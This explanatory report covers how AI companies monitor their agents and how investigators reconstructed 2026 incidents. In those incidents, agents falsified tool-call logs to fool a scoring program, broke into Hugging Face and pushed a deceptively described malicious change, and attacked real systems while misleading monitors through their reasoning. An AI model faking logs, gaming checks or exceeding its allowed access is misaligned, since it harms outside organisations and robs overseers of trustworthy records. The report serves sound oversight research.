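Anthropic treats monitoring as one of several reasons to think that its own agents will not sabotage it. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, the model its staff then used most, which ran both with and without a person operating it. The safeguards include automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, checks on proposed software changes, and security monitoring. Anthropic also counts informal monitoring by employees, who use the model every day and notice when something is odd.

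Anthropic judged the overall risk of sabotage to be "very low but not negligible", a conclusion that depends heavily on evidence about the model itself. It believed that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals that it pursued consistently, and that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the tests behind that belief. The monitoring's detection rate matters much more if Anthropic is wrong about the model, because the monitoring then has to find bad transcripts that would otherwise be few.

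Anthropic adds that sabotage would be very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. Sabotage would be highly plausible if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight, depending on the models' goals and how closely the company monitored them.

Anthropic has published results for the first automatic step. According to GovAI, the company constructs transcripts of harmful actions, called synthetic attacks, and reports how often its monitors flag them. It doesn't report how many of these transcripts get through the later filters to a person. The test of its hierarchical summaries also didn't measure how many harmful cases reached staff.

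### Ten bad transcripts among ten million

Anthropic's monitoring analysed a billion agent decisions in August 2026. If each transcript contained a hundred decisions, that would be ten million transcripts. Suppose that ten of them contain something a person needs to see.

Even a monitor that catches nine of the ten bad transcripts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would raise about 10,000 false alarms, because there are nearly ten million others. Only about one flagged transcript in 1,100 would be bad. If reviewers can read 50 a week, slightly more than the rate of moderate alerts at OpenAI up to March, they would need 200 weeks, or nearly four years, to get through one month's alarms.

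At 50 alarms a week, the reviewers would read about 217 of each month's alarms and fall further behind every month. If they picked alarms at random, they would find about one bad transcript every five months. The monitor would have flagged about 46 bad transcripts in that time.

The difficulty arises because bad transcripts are so rare. If 10,000 of the ten million were bad, the same monitor would flag 9,000 of them along with nearly 10,000 harmless ones, and nearly half the transcripts reviewers opened would be real cases. Human review therefore works well for frequent misbehaviour by agents, but OpenAI acknowledges in its account that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

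The monitor's false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.002% for people to be able to read each month's alarms. Checking agents more often produces more false alarms. If a monitor examines a ten-hour run every half hour, and each of the twenty checks has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the run has about a 2% chance of at least one. Frequent checks are still worthwhile because they allow an alert within 15 or 30 minutes.

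Reading fifty transcripts of 100,000 tokens each would take 260 hours, a full working week for six or seven people. If reviewers spent half an hour on each transcript, they would need 25 hours but would see only about a tenth of the text.

### What a further filter can discard

A company can ease the load by putting another filter between the monitor and the reviewers. Suppose that it dismisses 98% of the false alarms but also three of the nine bad transcripts. Reviewers then have 206 cases a month, which they can manage, and one in 34 is bad. Suppose also that they recognise half of the bad ones, about the proportion of wrong answers that participants caught in the Magentic-UI studies:

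| Stage | Bad transcripts left | Harmless transcripts left |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in a month | 10 | about 10 million |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 10,000 |
| Sent to a person | 6 | about 200 |
| Recognised by the person | 3 | not applicable |

A company with these results could truthfully announce that its monitor catches 90% of bad transcripts, although its staff recognise only 30%. The monitor still helps, because without it people would have found far fewer than three in a month. The monitor's rates here are invented, and a real one could do much better or much worse.

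A program could rank the alarms by how suspicious they look instead of accepting or dismissing each one, and reviewers could read from the top until they ran out of time. No alarm would be formally dismissed, but a bad transcript ranked 5,000th would still go unread.

The losses would be smallest if each filter made different mistakes. OpenAI's investigating agent has a good chance of correcting the earlier layers because it looks at more evidence than they do. That evidence can show, for instance, that an agent attacked a server because its task was to attack that server. But evidence that the agent was taking a cybersecurity test may also lead the investigator to dismiss a real case, by explaining an attack on somebody else's server as part of the exercise.

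Chetan Arora of Monash University, quoted in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, says a monitoring system can be only as good as the boundary it checks against, and that many organisations never write that boundary down. If nobody at the shop had said whether the invoice agent could use the customer database, the investigator would have to guess whether its use was authorised, and so would the person who read the investigator's report.

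The agent's own explanation may supply what is missing. OpenAI's reviewer reads the agent's reasoning along with its actions, and a sentence such as "I need this password to finish the tests" gives an innocent motive, which may be true. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, the monitor missed more violations when it also received the reasoning. The cause is unknown, but such sentences may have misled the monitor. If an investigator accepts the agent's account and repeats it in a report, the responder could mistake it for the investigator's independent finding. A company could reduce this risk by listing the actions first and marking which parts of the explanation come from the agent.

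Companies can go back to transcripts that their filters discarded if they keep them, but this is expensive. OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity to establish the extent of their unauthorised access, and The Indian Express reports that this costs more than $500,000 a day.

OpenAI can check its probes with less work by using the random 5% of unflagged transcripts that it passes to a model reviewer. If the reviewer found four bad cases in that sample, the probes had probably let through about eighty. But a reviewer that misses the same cases as the probes would find none, and the estimate would be zero. People could help reveal this problem for common failures by reading a small part of the sample, but for a failure that happens once in a million transcripts, they would have to read far too many.

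### How many bad cases reach a person

GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot tell from the published figures how effective either company's monitoring is. It recommends that companies report how much of their models' output they monitor, what fraction of synthetic attacks reaches human review, what fraction of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. In the example above, the second and third figures would be 60% and 50%, and would show losses that the monitor's 90% leaves out.

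Planting 100 synthetic attacks is enough for a useful estimate of what share reach a person. If 60 did, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%. But GovAI also asks companies to make the attacks resemble what a misaligned model would do, which is much harder to establish. An attack a researcher wrote in an afternoon may be easier to spot than one a capable agent worked out over days. Reviewers who know that most alarms are drills may also take real ones less seriously.

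OpenAI has addressed parts of this in later publications. It has given alert times for the replay and the September case, and by 18 November it claimed in *Managing frontier AI risk* to monitor all internal deployments that use tools. According to Diario TI, OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, and found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more than those based on two sibling models, Terra and Luna. Part of that advantage came from OpenAI writing the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind. OpenAI did not publish the detection rates or the share of test cases that reach a person.

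In its account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI accepts that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that findings from its own researchers' use of the models may not carry over to other settings. In March a member of its monitoring team answered the objection about obvious cases by arguing that the models' reasoning was then easy to monitor, so a monitor would probably notice a model planning to evade it. He also called adversarial testing a high priority. His first point is weaker now that OpenAI says Astra and its successor can evade such monitoring in some tests.

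Nearly all the figures for both companies are self-reported. For OpenAI, the exception comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. They spent three weeks in July and August testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the coding-agent traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. In March, OpenAI had put the unmonitored share at under 0.1%. The two figures differ by a factor of about a hundred, although they cover different months and the later one is something like an upper estimate.

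The exercise was a pilot, OpenAI could withhold information it considered confidential, and the testers examined the system before the expansion. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found and is still working on one. METR first wrote in its summary that all of them had been fixed, and corrected this on 29 October.

Outside evaluators plan more testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it. OpenAI has promised the evaluators access to some of the internal resources its researchers use, including monitoring systems.

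*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes what such evaluators should test. Under the proposal, companies would make specific claims that outsiders can try to refute, including that monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Trust matters because companies often build monitors from their own models, which might share the agents' blind spots or even cooperate with the agents. OpenAI's team said in March that it had several monitors, including older models, read each transcript. This protects against faults that are new in the latest model, but not against those shared by the whole model family.

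Evaluators have few established methods. In December the UK AI Security Institute wrote in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. A company could still run GovAI's test with what it already has, by mixing synthetic attacks into the ordinary stream of transcripts without telling reviewers which they are, and counting how many a person stops.

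## What investigators could reconstruct from the transcripts of the 2026 incidents

People who investigate an incident know that something went wrong and roughly when, while a monitor has to pick out bad transcripts without knowing whether there are any. But two teams of investigators in the summer of 2026 still had records far too long for anyone to read. METR and Redwood Research tried to explain what hundreds of OpenAI's agents had done together, while Anthropic searched its archives for runs in which an agent had reached the internet by mistake.

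### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain what they learned about the attack and how they learned it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

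The investigators worked from two main sources. One was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, about 87% of which were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. After reassembling what they could, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages, and they put the full total at more than 70,000. The other source was about 1,300 transcripts with complete reasoning traces, many several million tokens long. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person would need 34 working years to read them.

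At ten seconds each, a person could read the 63,000 messages in 175 hours, but would not understand many of them. The agents wrote in a compressed shorthand, and a message often made sense only to a reader who knew what its author had been working on. The investigators therefore had to connect each message with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read it.

### How models divided and summarised the record

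Agents tended to begin a message with a standard word for asking a question, claiming a task or reporting a result, so the first sorting grouped messages by their opening words, using simple text rules that required no judgement.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, to read the transcripts. It went through the full set twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as joining the attack, deceiving people or trying to alert them. Sol read each transcript in sections and listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5. Other instances of Sol, which the investigators call analysis agents, then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote reports. They often delegated parts of this work to agents of their own.

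The procedure resembles hierarchical summarisation, except that the lowest level searches for particular things instead of condensing everything. The reports were therefore unlikely to mention a behaviour unless a sweep was looking for it.

To find out what the agents were working on, the investigators had Sol pick the five most important messages an agent wrote, and the ten most important it read, in each stretch of transcript. An analysis agent drew up 56 categories of work, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a model related to Sol, assigned the messages to them. Terra confused attempts to alter transcripts with attempts to trick the scoring program so often that the investigators merged the two groups. They added the classification step at the last minute and had no time to check how much context Terra had received with each message.

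This work used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. By the last visit, OpenAI let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, more than a million times a person's reading speed.

### What people read and checked

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators read many of the board's messages and passages from many of the transcripts. Analysis agents had chosen most of these passages, OpenAI's researchers had pointed out some, and others were random. The investigators had hardly any time for the results of two sweeps, one on joint projects and one on how the agents organised themselves into teams.

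The investigators' best check tested whether they had the right transcripts. On their second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent look for where an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about Hugging Face, and the analysis agent could trace only three of those to the roughly 285 transcripts OpenAI had supplied by then. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity. It had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in.

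For the third visit, OpenAI instead supplied the transcripts that contained the board's location and the usual opening of its messages. The analysis agent now found the exact step for 93 messages in a new sample of 100, and a likely author for six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages. With one failure in 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to nearly 100%, so the claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. Many of the transcripts have gaps, and the investigators believe the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity.

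This check is more trustworthy than most of the analysis, even though Sol carried it out. When Sol identifies the step where an agent wrote a message, a person can look at that step to confirm it. If Sol misses an author who is in the transcripts, the estimate only becomes too pessimistic.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators also had to estimate these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them from neighbouring known times. Across 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.

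### How the account changed

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the team's understanding changed greatly on the third visit. The team learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, that one agent had coordinated much of the work, and how the agents had divided it among themselves. They did not understand many of these points reasonably well until the visit's final day. If the investigation had ended after the two days first planned, its account would have omitted all of these findings.

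Platformer, a technology newsletter, initially reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their exercises, but corrected this after reading the investigation's findings. The agents already knew how to produce the answer to any exercise. But they believed that a scoring program would check their transcripts for how they had obtained it, so they went looking for information about that program. OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

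The agents that entered Hugging Face and opened private data had no need to steal the answers, but to see this, an investigator had to connect the break-in with messages sent more than two days earlier. Someone who knew only about the break-in and the private data would naturally suspect that the agents were after the answers.

### Relying on GPT-5.6 Sol

Some of Sol's mistakes were ordinary. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most such errors, and they expect that they missed others.

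Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that wrote this up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, its account was even further from the truth. It suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

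The investigators' most serious caveat is that Sol may have misled them on purpose. About 5% of the agents in the incident were instances of Sol, and they cooperated with the other agents in activity they knew was forbidden. Wijk and colleagues worry that reading these transcripts could have made an analysis agent more inclined to collude too. They noticed no case of Sol lying, but are not confident they would have detected one.

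Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for careless AI output, because the team relied so heavily on AI to analyse what had happened. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they studied, but they were not good investigators. Each could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, and Greenblatt suspects that they had trouble getting informative work out of their own subagents.

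Greenblatt thinks that incidents are becoming harder to understand, and that better models are not making investigation easier quickly enough to make up for it. This is one investigator's judgement, based largely on one incident, but he also lists several circumstances that helped the team and may not last: the agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, they were not much more capable than people, and the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage from its own tools. He still believes that the team worked out the overall story and got a fairly good picture of how the agents reasoned about some important topics, including whether they knew that their actions were unwanted.

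### Transcripts that the agents had altered

Supervisors can usually trust the log of tool calls more than the agent's explanations, because other software keeps the log. Some of the ExploitGym agents made the log less reliable by faking which command they had run or what it had returned. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set.

All the cases found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents wanted to deceive a scoring program they imagined, not people, and they showed no interest in altering their reasoning traces, so an investigator could still read in the trace what an agent was trying to do to the log.

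The true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%. Sol's sweep missed several altered transcripts, including the one from the agent that founded the message board, and an earlier sweep for deception missed the practice entirely. A thorough falsification might also leave no sign. Wijk and colleagues reply that these crude tests are far from a perfect forgery, so they would expect to have seen some attempts in between. That argument is reasonable, but it assumes that Sol would have recognised those attempts.

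Estimates of the agents' intentions depended much more on the question put to the classifier. The final sweep found that at least 20% of the agents clearly expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier versions gave about 50%, but their criteria were looser and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

### How sure the investigators were

The investigators qualified their main conclusions differently depending on the evidence behind each:

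| Conclusion | Main evidence | How they qualify it |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Sol's sweep over all transcripts | The number is approximate, and some agents may have taken part only briefly |
| The attack was mainly a search for information about the scoring program | Reasoning traces and messages | This "seemed" to be the primary motive |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Three sweeps by Sol | Stronger examples may exist, especially if there were only a few |
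| No agent alerted a person | A sweep with ten hits, three to six of them genuine | Sol supplied the explanation of why the agents did not |
| No agent erased earlier parts of its transcript | Sweeps, and the agents' record of failed attempts | Agents may have managed it, particularly after 13 July |
| Something outside the agents stopped many of them at once on 12 July | The times at which transcripts end | The investigators do not know what it was |

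A person can check a passage that Sol cites, but when the conclusion was that something did not happen, the investigators had to trust that Sol would have detected it if it had happened.

### The limits on access

OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators beforehand. The questions did not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The only transcript the investigators saw from before 6 July showed agents already using an earlier message board, so they could not explain how this use of message boards began. They also could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts from reasoning traces, compared with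 more than a hundred in their private report.

Critics argued that an investigation on these terms was not truly independent, since OpenAI controlled the scope and could choose not to invite the same people back. Others objected to using Sol to examine an incident it had taken part in. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) warned that the account might be incomplete, because it covered only a small part of the episode and relied on AI investigators that sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong.

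Wijk and colleagues answer some of this in their report. OpenAI twice invited them back when they pointed out gaps, and the second time it supplied the much fuller set of transcripts. It had also shut its own researchers out of the unreleased model. The investigators took no payment apart from the free computing, and they say the text notes any removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

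These answers are good reasons to trust the account of 7 to 13 July. They don't help with the questions OpenAI excluded, and some of those, such as how training produced the behaviour, matter more for preventing another incident.

### Anthropic's search for runs that reached the internet

Anthropic had to search a much larger record. In four incidents, its Claude models attacked real organisations' systems while attempting hacking exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

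Anthropic found three of the incidents in July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts from runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The fourth dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic came across it only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

It attributes the miss to using an agentic search, which it chose because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In such a search, an agent decides what to look at as it goes. This is faster than applying the same test to every transcript, but it is hard to know afterwards what the agent covered. The agent missed a whole set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, so it could not have found the January incident however carefully it read the rest.

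The second, much broader search covered about 481 million transcripts, including all those from the team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training runs and the logs of subordinate agents. A simple filter scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. A person spending one minute on each of these would need 77 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

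### What a two-stage search can rule out

This search has a clearer scope than the first because the filter applied the same rule to every transcript. But as in the companies' routine monitoring, an incident had to pass both stages for anyone to notice it, and even a careful second stage can't recover what the filter discarded.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small test. A search that catches only 80% of incidents would still find all four 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar incident.

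Anthropic could test the filter by having Claude read a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the filter discarded. If Claude read 300,000 of them without error and found no incidents, Anthropic could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 of the discarded transcripts contained an incident. That would show that incidents were rare among the discarded transcripts, but not that there were none, because the limit still allows for up to 4,700.

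The search was also limited to Anthropic's archive. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic plans to assess those transcripts later.

### Trusting the model's explanation

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation, as Claude repeatedly stated in its reasoning traces. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

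In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of the run's tool calls, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1%.

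Anthropic then edited the transcript and resampled from just before the model committed to its plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of continuations that acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model gave up its original route only when the transcript included an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. In most conditions, therefore, the model's comments about the simulation explained little of its behaviour.

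Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew it was being misleading, and tests of the model's internal activations gave only weak hints. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

In another incident, an unreleased research model realised that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic resampled from the same point, the model backed away in only about 5.5% of continuations. The original transcript alone could therefore have led a reader to overestimate how reliably the model would stop once it understood the situation.

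The false explanation in Mythos 5's trace also affected one of Anthropic's automated offline monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. This matches the pattern in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation and makes it more plausible that a misleading trace caused that pattern. But the monitor caught the unreleased model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it caused. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents.

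Anthropic used language models to grade many of these results and could not check every grade by hand. It therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions.

Anthropic has engaged METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR may see transcripts from before and after the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. As written, these terms avoid several restrictions that critics objected to at OpenAI. Preparations for the investigation have already uncovered the January incident.

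### Finding an event and explaining joint conduct

Anthropic searched about 370,000 times as many transcripts as METR and Redwood Research analysed, but its task was easier in one respect, because its filter and reviewer could judge each transcript separately. Twice as many transcripts meant about twice as much work, which a company can divide among as many copies of a model as it can afford. When the search flagged a real incident, people could confirm it by reading that one transcript.

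To explain what the OpenAI agents did together, investigators had to read across transcripts. For example, several agents deliberately put their own exercises at risk. This might look like a blunder in one such agent's transcript, and only the messages show that another agent had asked it to run the experiment so that the rest could learn from the result. A sweep for attacks on Hugging Face would be unlikely to flag this behavior. The 1,200 agents also form about 719,000 pairs, although the message board helped investigators see which agents had been in contact.

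Missing records affect the two tasks differently. Anthropic missed an entire incident because it overlooked one set of transcripts, but its findings about the other three incidents did not depend on that set. OpenAI's investigators could establish from a small part of the record that an attack had taken place, but even with about 30% of the activity, they still didn't know how the agents had organised themselves.

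A proposed explanation also needs to be tested by experiment, such as by changing the evidence a model sees and checking whether it behaves differently. Anthropic could do this with its models, but OpenAI's investigators couldn't do it with the model behind most of the attack. Their account of its motives therefore rests largely on what the agents wrote, a kind of evidence Anthropic later decided it had trusted too much.

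The agents' actions support that account. They spent days trying to deceive a scoring program even though the correct answers were already available, and some sacrificed their own chances of success to help others. Agents that only wanted the answers would have had no reason to do this. It is less certain why they were so willing to help one another. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which could explain it, but that question was outside the agreed scope.

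The investigators spent part of their six days estimating when each action took place and tracing messages back to their authors. A company that runs many agents at once could spare investigators this work by having its own software record the time of every action and the sender and readers of every message, in a log that the agents cannot change.
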